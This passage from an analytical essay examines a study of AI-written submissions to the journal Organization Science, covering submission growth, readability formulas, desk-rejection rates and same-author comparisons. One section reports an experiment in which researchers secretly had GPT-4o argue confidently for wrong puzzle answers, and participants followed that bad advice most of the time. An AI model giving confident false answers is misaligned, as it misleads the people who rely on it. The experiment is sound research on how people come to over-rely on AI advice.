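For the later period it is possible to put rough bounds on the two groups. The growth rates above imply about 150 submissions a month in 2025. If 30% had minimal AI writing, that is 45 a month, compared with at least 83 before the launch, and the remaining 105 had some AI writing. Total submissions were up by 50 to 60 a month. Even if AI caused all of that growth, 45 to 55 of the 105 manuscripts with AI writing replaced ones that scholars would otherwise have written without it. If other factors would have increased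 submissions too, the number of replacements is higher. (The calculation assumes that submissions would not have fallen without AI, and it combines the share at the end of the period with the average volume for 2025, so the numbers are only approximate.)

AI can also increase the number of manuscripts that the detector classifies as human-written. An author who uses it only to clean data and write code may finish three papers in the time two used to take. The bands can therefore understate AI's effect on volume as well as overstate it.

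I would be surprised if AI explained none of the rise, though, since the growth is so much faster than the earlier trend.

### The rival explanations

Gartenberg and colleagues name three other possible reasons for the increase: reduced backlogs, more productive scholars and the journal's reputation. They test none of these, arguing instead that the change in the mix points to AI, and by the last newsletter essay they call their analyses "unambiguous" on this point. That is too strong, because the mix would have changed in the same way if some other factor had raised submissions while scholars everywhere took up chatbots.

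They don't specify whose backlogs they mean, but the journal did reduce its own. When the current editors took over in January 2023, 306 manuscripts were waiting for a decision, and a year later 175 were. Faster decisions can attract authors, and they can also raise submissions across a field without anyone writing more. An author can try two journals a year if each takes six months to reject a paper, and three if each takes four months, so submissions go up by half with the same number of papers. Quick desk rejections have the same effect. Publishers could match titles and abstracts across the journals that use ScholarOne to find out how many of the additional submissions are new papers and how many have already been rejected elsewhere.

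Greater productivity overlaps with AI as an explanation, because AI may have made scholars more productive. It is a separate explanation if, for example, scholars were finishing projects that the pandemic had delayed. There may also be more scholars, a possibility the editors don't list. They ran one version of their comparison of schools without mainland China and Hong Kong because they were concerned that schools with the fastest-growing researcher populations were driving the results. Growth in the number of researchers could also be driving the 42% figure.

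In a mid-2024 report, when submissions were up 22%, the editors of Organization Science hoped the journal's reputation was the reason, specifically "authors' recognition that we'll provide a fast and fair process". They also announced that the journal's impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite its recent articles, had recovered from 4.1 to 4.9. That news probably came too late to explain the extra submissions in early 2024, when the latest published figure was down 21%. But the journal was also returning papers faster, adding editors and reaching out to scholars in China through the messaging app WeChat, and any of these could have brought in new authors.

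Manufacturing & Service Operations Management (M&SOM), another INFORMS journal, also received 42% more submissions in 2024–25 than in 2022–23, based on the January–September counts in M&SOM's *Fall 2025 MSOM Business Meeting* (2025). Organization Science's reputation therefore probably doesn't fully explain its increase. But Organization Science's estimated growth in 2025 was about twice the 17% that Dahl (2026) reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* for journals on ScholarOne as a whole. Something about this journal, or about journals on the lists that schools use, may have added to a general rise.

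Special issues could also distort the comparison, since submissions to them cluster around a deadline. A month before the April 2026 deadline for an issue on the Global South, the journal had almost 50 submissions. Based on earlier issues, Pierce expected over 90% of the total to arrive in the last three days, according to the Organization Science newsletter. That deadline came after the study's data ended, but if the later window contained more such deadlines than the earlier one, the measured increase would be larger. Gartenberg and colleagues don't report special-issue submissions separately.

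The journal has records of how often each author has submitted over the past 15 years, so the editors could help narrow down the cause of the growth by dividing it into submissions from new authors and additional manuscripts from existing ones. If there were more new authors but each author submitted as much as before, that would point toward reputation or a larger field, although AI may also help people submit who otherwise wouldn't have.

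A better test would follow the authors who submitted in 2021 and 2022. The editors could check whether each author submitted more often after their first high-scoring abstract, and compare them over the same months with authors whose abstracts kept scoring low. If submissions increased only in the first group, the case that AI caused the increase would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be conclusive, because an author under pressure to publish more might start using a chatbot but would have submitted more even without it.

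Publishing the monthly number of submissions in each band would also help, because readers could then recompute the 42% with whichever dates they think are right. The article shows these numbers only as lines on a chart. INFORMS's confidentiality rules should allow their release, since monthly totals are highly aggregated.

### How news outlets reported the figure

Some news outlets misreported the 42% rise in submissions as a rise in the use of AI in submissions. Rediff's *AI Impact* (2026) made this mistake in its opening, although it later quoted the editors correctly on submission volume. Telecomlive made the same mistake in its headline, *AI use in scientific submissions to major academic journal up by 42%*.

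The mistake makes the spread of AI writing look much slower than it was. Before the launch, the journal received about 5 manuscripts a month that scored above 15%, and most or all of those were false positives. Since the launch it has received an average of 50 a month, and by 2025 the number had reached roughly 100 a month.

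## Measures of writing quality

Gartenberg and colleagues used software to compute nine measures of writing quality for the abstracts, and nobody rated the prose itself. The claim that writing quality has declined is based mostly on one of these measures, Flesch Reading Ease.

### The Flesch formula

Flesch published his formula in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

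Longer sentences and longer words lower the score. Text that scores between 0 and 30 is considered very difficult and suitable only for college-educated readers. Even a college graduate may not understand text that scores below zero. Management abstracts already scored near the bottom of this scale before chatbots. *Is the readability of abstracts decreasing in management research?* (Graf-Vlachy, 2021) scored 28,345 abstracts from 17 leading management journals, including Organization Science, and found an average of about 13.

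The following passages describe the same invented study. The first is plain:

> We examine why some teams learn faster than others. In forty sales teams, employees learned more slowly when their managers changed often, because new managers abandoned routines that had worked.

The second turns most of the verbs into nouns:

> We provide an examination of variation in team learning. Across forty sales teams, frequent replacement of managers produced a reduction in knowledge acquisition, reflecting the discontinuation of previously effective routines.

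Each passage has 30 words in two sentences, so both lose 1.015 × 15 = 15.2 points for sentence length. The plain version has 47 syllables, or 1.57 per word, and scores 59.1. The other has 66 syllables, or 2.2 per word, and scores 5.5. The difference of almost 54 points comes entirely from the 19 extra syllables.

### The other eight measures

Three of the other measures are also readability formulas, with higher values meaning harder text. A fourth counts nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "examination" from "examine". The table gives the scores of the two passages.

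| Measure | What it depends on | Plain | Nominalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | Sentence length and syllables per word, converted to a US school grade | 8.7 | 16.2 |
| Gunning FOG | Sentence length and the share of words with three or more syllables, apart from words that are long only because of endings such as "-ing" | 12.7 | 18.0 |
| SMOG | The number of words with three or more syllables per sentence | 12.2 | 15.9 |
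| Nominalization | Nouns with endings such as "-tion" or "-ment", per sentence | 0 | 3 |

The remaining four measures rely on lists of words and patterns, which the online appendix by Gartenberg and colleagues describes:

- **Passive voice** is the share of sentences with a form of "to be" followed by a past participle.
- **Jargon** is the percentage of words that match a list of more than 70 terms, including "synergy", "paradigm" and "utilize".
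- **Hedging** is the number of cautious expressions per sentence, such as "might", "somewhat" and "we suggest".
- **Specificity** adds points for numbers, sample sizes, statistical notation and named methods, and subtracts points for vague words such as "various".

These measures are crude. The specificity score also gives two points for theory words such as "proposition", and it counts a made-up number the same as a real one. The hedging list includes "we argue", which scholars often use just to introduce a claim. SMOG is meant for texts of at least 30 sentences, so the software has to extrapolate for an abstract.

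### Results for abstracts

Gartenberg and colleagues found that Flesch scores changed little from 2013 until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then fell steeply. Graf-Vlachy found a decline in earlier decades, but of only about 1.7 points per decade, which would be hard to see on a chart of monthly scores.

Flesch readability scores have a correlation of −0.4 with Pangram scores, so Pangram scores can account for about 16% of the variation in readability (0.4 squared). Many human-written abstracts are also hard to read, but nearly all of the most readable abstracts are human-written, both before and after ChatGPT's release.

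AI-heavy abstracts also scored as harder to read on the other readability formulas, and they contained more jargon and more nominalizations. They did better on the remaining three measures, with less passive voice, less hedging and more specific detail. Gartenberg and colleagues describe AI text as more direct and specific but harder to read, and add in a note that less hedging and more active writing could be a sign of overconfidence. Since three of the nine measures improved, the statement in their own abstract that writing quality has declined is a judgment that readability matters more than directness.

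The editors compared abstracts by the same author to test whether people who use AI are simply worse writers. Across all authors, moving from a Pangram score of 0 to 1 was associated with a drop of 1.36 SD in readability. Among manuscripts by the same author, the drop was between 0.95 and 1.11 SD, depending on the other controls. At least two-thirds of the gap remains when the author stays the same, which is fairly strong evidence that AI changes the prose. It isn't conclusive, because most papers have several authors, and a different coauthor may have written each abstract. Authors may also turn to AI for papers that are harder to explain.

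*The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026) reports that AI writing is also associated with lower Flesch scores outside management, in the abstracts of US grant proposals and of funded grants.

### How big was the fall?

The headline figure of 1.28 SD is the difference between two single months, January 2021 and January 2026. The averages for the whole period since ChatGPT's release suggest a much smaller change:

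| AI band | Share of manuscripts | Average readability (SD) | Contribution to the fall (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 58% | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 15–30% | 16% | −0.33 | 0.07 |
| 30–70% | 15% | −0.61 | 0.11 |
| 70%+ | 10% | −1.27 | 0.14 |
| All | 100% | −0.25 | 0.37 |

The last column is an estimate. Zero on this scale is the average of all manuscripts since 2013, so if the recent ones average −0.25, the older ones must average about 0.12, a total decline of about 0.37 SD. The three bands with AI writing account for almost nine-tenths of this decline. That supports the claim that AI writing explains nearly all of it, although the two upper bands alone account for only about two-thirds. The lowest band is also slightly below the older average, as one would expect if it contains some AI writing that the detector missed.

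As with the counts of submissions, an average over 39 months understates the current problem. If 30% of manuscripts are now in the lowest band, and the rest are spread over the other bands in the same proportions as in the table, the current average would be about −0.45, nearly 0.6 SD below the level before ChatGPT. Comparing the two Januaries gives a drop about twice as large.

Chance explains some of the difference, since a monthly average based on about 100 manuscripts typically varies by 0.1 SD. Extreme scores add to this variation. The lowest score in the dataset is 12.9 SD below average, which is enough to lower the average for a month of 100 manuscripts by 0.13 SD. Scores like that probably come from missing punctuation, since a 200-word abstract without periods counts as one sentence and loses 203 points for sentence length. Graf-Vlachy dropped abstracts with fewer than three sentences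 for this reason, but the appendix to the Organization Science study contains no such rule.

January 2021 also seems to have been an unusually readable month. The editors' readability chart runs from −1 to 1, so if it shows monthly averages, a fall of 1.28 SD fits on it only if January 2021 was at least 0.28 SD above average. Readability may also have worsened within the bands by 2026, but the editors don't report band averages by year. Comparing the averages for all of 2021 and all of 2025 would have given a better headline figure.

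The study doesn't give the size of an SD in Flesch points. The fit of Graf-Vlachy's regression implies about 13 points among abstracts in the same journal, so 1.28 SD would be roughly 17 points. If sentences stayed the same length, a fall of that size would require one extra syllable in every fifth word, equivalent to replacing "use" with "utilize" twenty times in a 200-word abstract. The estimated fall of 0.37 SD since ChatGPT's release is about 5 points, or nearly three decades of the earlier trend that Graf-Vlachy found.

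### Do the formulas measure quality?

Gartenberg and colleagues list several objections from early readers of the study: the measures could be poor proxies for quality, poor writing could reflect the authors rather than the AI, or AI could help non-native speakers but not others. They reply that all traditional measures of writing quality decline significantly with AI use, and that readers seem to strongly believe beforehand that AI improves writing.

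This reply is a weak answer to the first objection because the four readability formulas all combine sentence length with some measure of long words, so they would probably agree whether or not they measure quality. The same-author comparison is a better answer to the second objection. The editors don't report testing the third objection for readability, which would require comparing the effect of AI writing on abstracts from English-speaking countries with its effect on abstracts from other countries.

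Jana Thiel, an associate professor at the business school EDHEC, develops the first objection in *In defense of more and better AI in the production and review* (2026). Thiel argues that Flesch Reading Ease measures Anglo-American preferences, such as short sentences, common words and linear arguments, rather than theoretical sophistication or conceptual precision. Someone trained in the German philosophical tradition may score badly and still have excellent ideas. Thiel also points to the better results on hedging, passive voice and specificity, and says a claim about the quality of manuscripts would need an analysis of their intellectual contributions.

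Thiel is right that the formula can't measure ideas. The passages about sales teams report the same finding but score almost 54 points apart, and a nonsensical abstract in short words would score higher than both. Graf-Vlachy compared pairs of texts describing the same research in the Strategic Management Journal, which publishes a summary for managers alongside each research abstract. For seven articles in one issue, the managers' summaries averaged 31 and the research abstracts 20.

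The cultural argument has some basis too. According to *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025), researchers set the weights in the traditional formulas using reading-comprehension data from native English speakers. But culture explains very little of the study's result. Teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries scored only 0.086 SD lower than others, and their heavier use of AI may account for part of that. In Graf-Vlachy's data, abstracts from English-speaking countries scored slightly lower than the rest, by 0.6 points. Even a complete shift in the journal's authors from English-speaking countries to non-English-speaking ones would change readability far too little to explain the fall.

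*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) reports a more basic objection, that scientific text can properly have long words and sentences. A specialist reads "institutionalization" without effort, and replacing it with several shorter words might make the sentence less precise. The formulas penalize a necessary technical term as much as a needlessly long synonym.

### What readers think

Comparisons with human ratings suggest that the formulas only loosely track how readable people find a text. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared the formulas with people's reading-ease ratings of 60 summaries of ten scientific papers. Flesch Reading Ease had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings, FOG 0.21 and Flesch-Kincaid 0.16. Five language models that judged the same summaries had correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. Readers gave one summary, about acute respiratory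 distress syndrome, 4.05 out of 5, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The summary explained the term as a very serious lung disease, which helps readers but doesn't make the words shorter.

*Readability Reconsidered* (2025) also found that methods based on language models matched human judgments better than the formulas did across five datasets. The Automated Readability Index, a formula similar to Flesch-Kincaid, had rank correlations with human judgments of 0.33 to 0.56 in absolute value on four of the datasets, but only 0.07 on the summaries of scientific papers that Cachola and colleagues used. The formulas therefore seem weakest on the kind of text closest to a journal abstract. However, these summaries were for general readers, and neither paper tested how management scholars read abstracts in their own field.

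The editors describe the measures on which AI did worse more strongly than the evidence from human readers supports. In an essay that Newport quotes, they say these measures capture "whether a reader can actually parse and absorb the prose".

Scholars may also judge hard-to-read work more favorably. In Armstrong's *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (1980), the prestige of ten management journals correlated at 0.7 with their FOG scores. Armstrong then gave 32 faculty members passages from management journals, varying the readability but not the content. They rated the research as more competent when the passage was harder to read.

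A larger experiment found the opposite. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had professional editors revise 30 papers by economics PhD students, spending about six hours on each. Eighteen writing experts and 30 economists then each judged five original papers and five edited ones, without knowing that some had been edited. The writing experts rated the edited papers 0.53 SD easier to read and 0.6 SD better written overall. The economists rated them 0.2 SD better as research and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference.

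This study is better evidence than Armstrong's because it covers more papers and the economists saw each paper in full, though they typically spent under five minutes on it. It shows that prose can affect how scholars judge the same research. The editors also reorganized introductions and made the main message easier to find, so the study doesn't validate the Flesch formula. But their guidelines do recommend simple words, few nominalizations and little hedging. By those standards, the AI-heavy abstracts at Organization Science were worse on word simplicity and nominalizations but better on hedging.

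The same kind of experiment could settle much of the dispute. The journal could ask scholars to rate a few hundred submitted abstracts for clarity, without showing them the Pangram scores, and check whether abstracts with high Pangram scores get lower ratings. Until then, the results show that AI-heavy abstracts have longer words and more abstract nouns, and that readers probably find them harder to read. They provide little evidence about the research itself. The relationship between dense prose and quality also varies. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) found that dense prose went with better publication outcomes for human-written papers and worse ones for AI-assisted papers.

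### Are newer models easier to read?

The Organization Science study can't show whether writing quality changed as models changed, because its band averages combine text from the first version of ChatGPT with text from models released three years later. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (Hubarava and Ineichen, 2026) provides the best recent evidence. It analyzed 638,937 abstracts of preprints, which are papers that authors post online before peer review. The abstracts run to April 2026 and cover AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine. In all four fields, readability scores worsened faster after November 2022 than before.

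Longer words account for between 54% and 94% of the change in the Flesch-Kincaid trend, depending on the field, while sentence length contributed little. The grammar became simpler in one respect, as phrases were less deeply nested. The formulas don't measure nesting, so readers might find the new abstracts somewhat easier to follow than their scores suggest. Hubarava and Ineichen caution that they measured properties of texts, not how hard people find them to read.

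Use of "delve", a well-known sign of early ChatGPT prose, rose and then fell, but the number of syllables per word kept rising. Authors or developers may have removed the most recognizable habits of AI writing without making it more readable, although the data don't show which model, if any, produced a given abstract.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in papers from CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. Their average Flesch score entered the "very difficult" range in 2022 and had fallen to 18.68 by 2026. Small words such as "of", "is" and "are" became rarer as authors used denser noun phrases, writing "user interface adaptation" instead of "adaptation of the user interface". But CHI abolished its page limits in 2021, which may also have changed how people write.

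*Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied 15 readability measures to papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and to preprints in the field. Readability declined after about 2015, and declined faster after late 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Chatbots probably sped up an existing trend in that field, whereas abstracts submitted to Organization Science had barely changed in the decade before ChatGPT.

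## What editors decided about manuscripts with more AI writing

Editors and reviewers judge a manuscript's argument and evidence, which the readability formulas don't measure. Their decisions are therefore the study's best evidence of whether manuscripts with more AI writing contain weaker research.

### Outcomes in each band

Gartenberg and colleagues counted the first-round outcomes of the 4,715 scored manuscripts that arrived after ChatGPT's release:

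| AI band | Manuscripts | Desk-rejected | Sent to review | Rejected after review | Revise-and-resubmit | Neither outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 1,204 (43.7%) | 1,550 | 1,124 | 329 (11.9%) | 97 |
| 15–30% | 771 | 300 (38.9%) | 471 | 312 | 101 (13.1%) | 58 |
| 30–70% | 717 | 407 (56.8%) | 310 | 222 | 40 (5.6%) | 48 |
| 70%+ | 473 | 329 (69.6%) | 144 | 83 | 15 (3.2%) | 46 |

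The percentages are shares of all manuscripts in the band, and the last column is what remains after subtracting the other outcomes.

The article's text overstates the gap in desk rejection rates between manuscripts above and below the 30% line. By the editors' own counts, they desk-rejected 736 of 1,190 manuscripts above the line (61.8%) and 1,504 of 3,525 below it (42.7%), a gap of 19 percentage points. The text calls the rate above the line "nearly 30 percentage points higher" and reports a "60%–80% relative increase", but both figures fit only manuscripts scoring 70% or more. The relative increase for all manuscripts above 30% is 45%. Manuscripts whose abstracts scored between 30% and 70% had a desk rejection rate 14 points above that of manuscripts below the line.

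Thiel suspects that the "sharp divide" at 30% is partly an artifact of how the editors grouped the scores. The desk rejection rate is 18 points higher in the 30–70% band than in the 15–30% band, but a steady rise between scores of 20% and 60% could produce the same table as a sudden jump at 30%. Plotting the rejection rate in five-point score bands would distinguish between the two.

Manuscripts in the 15–30% band did slightly better than those in the lowest band. The difference in revise-and-resubmit rates could easily be chance, as the editors note (p = 0.387). The difference in desk rejection is harder to attribute to chance, which would produce a gap that large about 1 time in 60, according to a simple test. These differences don't show that light AI use helps, because up to one in six manuscripts in this band may be false positives. The online appendix also shows that teams with more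 previous submissions to the journal were slightly more likely to be in this band, and experienced authors may simply write better papers.

The revise-and-resubmit rates also need a correction, because many recent manuscripts had no decision yet. In the 70%+ band, 46 of the 144 manuscripts listed as sent to review had neither been rejected nor invited to revise, compared with 97 of 1,550 in the lowest band. Most were probably still pending, since AI-heavy manuscripts tended to arrive later. Some may not have reached reviewers. In every band, the desk rejections and the manuscripts sent to review add up to the total, so any manuscript that no editor had screened yet must be counted as sent to review.

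If the undecided manuscripts turn out like the reviewed ones that got a decision, 12.7% of the lowest band and 4.7% of the highest will get an invitation to revise. The lowest band's rate would then be 2.7 times the highest band's, instead of almost four times. The article's overall rejection rates, 84.6% for the lowest band and 87.1% for the highest, look similar because their totals include undecided manuscripts. Among manuscripts with a decision, the rates are 88% and 96%.

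The 3.2% figure is the share of AI-heavy papers invited to revise, not the share that the journal will publish. Most human-written manuscripts also fail. An author who cares about the number of publications could still gain by writing faster with a chatbot, although Carrigan, in *Using LLMs to help you write papers doesn’t help you get them published*, quotes the passage about the 30% line and infers that going faster brings no real rewards. Suppose a chatbot lets an author write three papers in the time that one used to take. Three submissions with a 4.7% chance each produce 0.14 invitations on average, slightly more than the 0.13 from one submission with a 12.7% chance. The journal then has three manuscripts to handle instead of one.

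### Separating AI writing from other factors

The bands differ in more than AI writing, so the editors ran regressions with desk rejection as the outcome. These cover 6,725 manuscripts submitted since January 2021. The AI coefficient shrinks as they take more factors into account:

| Factors held constant | AI coefficient |
|---|---|
| Readability | 0.299 |
| Readability and quarter of submission | 0.266 |
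| The same, plus non-native English team | 0.187 |
| The same, plus editor | 0.188 |

The gap between a manuscript scoring 0 and one scoring 1 falls from 30 percentage points (the article's text gives the coefficient as 0.293) to 19. Most of the decline comes from controlling for whether all the authors worked outside English-speaking countries. Comparing manuscripts that the same editor handled makes almost no difference, so the gap does not arise because strict editors received more AI writing.

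Readability explains little of the 26-point gap in desk rejection rates between the highest and lowest bands. An abstract that was one standard deviation easier to read was 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to be desk rejected. Abstracts in the highest band were 1.3 standard deviations harder to read than those in the lowest, which accounts for three or four points of the gap.

Gartenberg and colleagues describe the AI coefficient as independent of writing quality and infer that editors also saw weaknesses in the research itself. They may well be right, but the regression controls only for the Flesch score, which doesn't detect padding, repetition or vague claims. An editor could have rejected a manuscript for those writing flaws without finding anything wrong with the research.

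### Teams outside English-speaking countries

The largest coefficient in these regressions is for non-native English teams, which were 32 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than other teams with the same Pangram score and readability. For an abstract of average readability with no AI writing, the regression implies a desk rejection rate of about 60% for non-native English teams and 28% for other teams.

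Language is only one possible reason for the gap. The article counts the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, South Africa and New Zealand as English-speaking. A team with at least one author in any of these countries belongs to the comparison group, so the gap may partly reflect the value of having a coauthor who knows the journal and its debates. The editors also mention differences in topic, theoretical framing, methods and style, and they acknowledge in a note that author identity could bias decisions.

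Thiel considers this a key finding that the editors should have examined more closely. Thiel thinks many non-native authors write proper English but organize complex arguments in unfamiliar ways, which editors and reviewers mistake for poor writing. Sentence and word length can't explain the gap, because the small difference in readability between the two groups accounts for only about a fifth of a point in the regression. But the Flesch formula doesn't measure how an argument is organized, so the study neither supports nor refutes Thiel's explanation.

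To separate some of the possibilities, the journal could hide authors' names and affiliations from the screening editors for a random half of new manuscripts. If the gap narrowed for that half, the authors' identities would be part of the cause; otherwise, the cause would more likely be in the manuscripts.

These teams also took up AI more than others did. After ChatGPT's release, their average Pangram score rose by 0.063 more than that of other teams. They were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in each of the two upper bands.

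The editors conclude that AI is "not leveling the playing field". Their main evidence is an interaction term, which measures whether the link between AI writing and desk rejection differs between non-native English teams and other teams. If chatbots helped non-native English teams avoid desk rejection, the coefficient should be clearly negative. It is −0.006, with a margin of error of about 9 points in either direction. AI writing was therefore associated with more desk rejections in both groups, by roughly the same amount.

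AI-heavy manuscripts from these teams did worse than their other manuscripts, but this doesn't show how the same manuscripts would have done without a chatbot. Checking whether the 32-point gap has narrowed since ChatGPT's release would be a more direct test of the playing field. The editors ran a before-and-after comparison for Pangram scores but did not publish one for rejections.

They make the same claim about newcomers to the journal, but with less support. A team with one standard deviation more previous submissions scored only 0.003 lower on AI writing, so newcomers used it only slightly more. None of the published regressions tests whether AI writing affected newcomers' chances differently.

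### Decisions after review

For manuscripts that passed desk review, the editors ran similar regressions with rejection after review as the outcome. The AI coefficient is 0.072 when they hold the team's location, the quarter and the editor constant. The coefficient for non-native English teams is 0.081. The article's text describes both as nearly half the size of the coefficients for desk rejection, but its tables show that they fell by about 60% and 75%.

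The true link between AI writing and rejection may be somewhat stronger than the regression estimates. The regressions include about 3,800 manuscripts, which matches the total that editors had not desk-rejected, so they seem to include manuscripts that were still undecided. Those would count as not rejected, and a disproportionate number of them had a lot of AI writing. Comparing manuscripts from the same quarter only partly corrects this.

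At this stage the two groups do differ, with an interaction coefficient of −0.143, significant at the 5% level. For teams with at least one author in an English-speaking country, moving from a score of 0 to 1 was associated with a 10.8-point increase in the rejection rate. For non-native English teams, the corresponding change was a 3.5-point decrease (10.8 − 14.3), which is probably too small to distinguish from zero. Gartenberg and colleagues interpret this cautiously, writing that AI did not help these teams but did not hurt them a second time.

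Specialists who read a whole paper may care less about its prose than an editor screening it does, an explanation closer to Thiel's. Selection could also produce the same result. If editors desk-reject most AI-heavy manuscripts from non-native English teams, the few that survive are probably unusually strong and would do well with reviewers whether or not a chatbot had improved the text. The available data fit both explanations.

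### Manuscripts by the same author

The most informative comparison is in the online appendix. Gartenberg and colleagues took first authors who had submitted at least twice and compared each author's manuscripts with one another. This removes whatever stays the same about an author, such as training, ability and reputation with the editors. The last column of the table is calculated from the published standard errors:

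| Outcome | Manuscripts | AI coefficient across authors | AI coefficient for the same author | 95% range for the same author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk rejection | 2,447 | 0.252 | 0.055 | −0.06 to 0.17 |
| Any rejection | 2,447 | 0.139 | 0.038 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Rejection after review | 1,371 | 0.169 | 0.101 | −0.10 to 0.30 |

Across authors, a manuscript scoring 1 was 25 percentage points more likely to be desk rejected than one scoring 0. Between manuscripts by the same author, the difference was about 5 points, and none of the same-author results is statistically significant.

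Thiel argues that this result, which the editors discuss mainly in a note, could have been the headline finding. Thiel writes that it shows the effect is "entirely about who uses AI heavily" and not about the use itself. If so, measures to reduce AI use might miss the main problem.

"Entirely" goes too far, because a non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no effect. The range for desk rejection includes zero, but also a penalty of 15 points, which is large enough to matter to any author. For decisions after review, the estimate fell from 17 points to 10, but its margin of error grew by more than half, so comparing the two estimates provides very little evidence either way.

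The same-author estimates could also be too low. They rely on differences between abstracts by the same person, which are smaller than the differences between people. Random error in the Pangram score makes up a larger share of these smaller differences and pulls the estimates toward zero. The estimates could also be too high if authors use AI more on their weaker papers, since some of the apparent penalty would then be due to the papers' lower quality.

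Another limitation is that the sample contains 2,447 of the 6,725 manuscripts and leaves out every first author who submitted only once, including anyone who generated one paper with a chatbot and never submitted again. But the gap across authors was, if anything, larger among repeat submitters than in the full sample, so they are not a group in which AI writing hardly mattered to begin with.

Even so, the estimate for desk rejection fell by almost four-fifths, and the original 25 points lie well outside the new range. Differences between authors probably explain most of the gap in desk rejections, though AI writing itself could still have a modest effect.

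Gartenberg and colleagues reply in their note that the two estimates are confounded. An author may use AI because a paper already has problems, and the data can't separate the effect of AI from the manuscript's quality or from editors' bias about who wrote it. They add that the consequence for the journal is similar either way, because it receives too many AI submissions.

This is a fair point about workload. After ChatGPT's release, manuscripts scoring above 30% made up a quarter of submissions and a third of desk rejections. But it doesn't answer Thiel's objection, which is about the remedy. Advice to write without chatbots would raise the quality of submissions if chatbots make good scholars' papers worse, but if weaker authors merely use chatbots more, it would change the style of their manuscripts and not the research. The editors also tell authors that AI writing "does not appear to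 benefit" them, which the same-author result supports. There is much less evidence for the editors' suggestion that it may hurt some authors.

The article also says that the effect of writing quality remains significant when comparing manuscripts by the same author. But the appendix table it cites compares the readability of those manuscripts and doesn't test whether readability changed the decision.

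### Weak papers and "cognitive surrender"

Gartenberg and colleagues suggest two reasons why manuscripts with more AI writing did worse. Authors with weak papers may turn to a chatbot as a last resort, hoping that polished prose will make up for missing work. Or authors may accept a chatbot's output without thinking it through. Shaw and Nave (2026) call this cognitive surrender in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*.

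Shaw and Nave, both at the Wharton School, ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Some participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and to argue confidently for the tempting wrong answer to the others.

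In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot got 46% of the puzzles right. Those with access got 71% right when the chatbot was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, so bad advice left them worse off than no advice. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers 80% of the time. Access also made people more confident (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

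A 30-second limit in the second experiment lowered accuracy but did not remove the pattern. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they were right. These participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, while the others did so 20% of the time. They still did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right.

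The experiments are well designed, but their tasks differ greatly from academic writing. Gartenberg and colleagues write that the evidence shows AI use inflating "authors' confidence", but the participants solved short puzzles rather than writing papers. Scholars have months to check a manuscript and a career at stake, which should make surrender less likely. But they wait weeks or months for a decision, while participants in the third experiment got immediate feedback, and they may not learn from a desk rejection which paragraph lacked substance. Because Shaw and Nave introduced payment and feedback together, their results don't show which of the two made people more careful.

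The same-author comparison also suggests that neither explanation is the main cause. If people used chatbots mostly to rescue their weaker papers, or if chatbots made them think less carefully, their AI-heavy manuscripts should be rejected more often than their other work. The best estimate of that difference is 5 percentage points for desk rejection, but the gap to be explained is 25 points. Differences between authors fit better, such as research skill, familiarity with the journal, or access to colleagues who will read a draft. Chatbots may also have enabled submissions from people who previously would not have finished a manuscript in English.

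### Could editors recognize AI writing?

Editors may also have recognized AI prose and rejected manuscripts because of it. The desk rejection rate would then partly measure their dislike of AI writing, and would be much weaker evidence about the research. Gartenberg and colleagues consider this unlikely given the period they studied, and believe editors were judging overall quality.

The argument based on the period is not a strong one for 2025, when much of the AI writing arrived. Murray recalled that editors at their meeting in Hong Kong discussed "weightless, hard-to-parse manuscripts", according to the University of Oregon, and the Toronto scholar Joel Baum has called them "research-shaped objects". Editors who used such phrases had noticed a type of manuscript, whether or not they knew what produced it. Some deputy editors handle more than 250 manuscripts a year, about one every working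 day. An editor who reads that many will probably start to recognize the ones that sound alike.

By late 2026, some scholars had no doubt that they could recognize AI-written manuscripts. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes receiving three review requests in two months for manuscripts that were largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required authors to disclose their use of AI, but each disclosure was missing or incomplete. Munger, who also edits a journal, complained to the editors, who said they would take no action on the undisclosed use. This is one reader's judgment, made after the study's data end, but it shows how quickly the assumption that editors can't recognize AI writing may have become outdated.

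The same-author result is a better reason to doubt that prejudice explains most of the gap. An editor who rejects prose that sounds like a chatbot should reject it from everyone, including authors whose other manuscripts do well. A large penalty would therefore appear in the same-author comparison, but the difference there is about 5 points and almost certainly below 20. A smaller penalty remains possible, and the editors could look for one by checking whether manuscripts with the same Pangram score became more likely to be rejected from 2023 to 2025, as chatbot prose became familiar.

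An editor can also recognize AI writing and still judge the paper fairly. The style might make the editor suspect a chatbot and read more closely. If the argument then turns out to be empty, the paper deserves to be rejected.

### What happened to the manuscripts later

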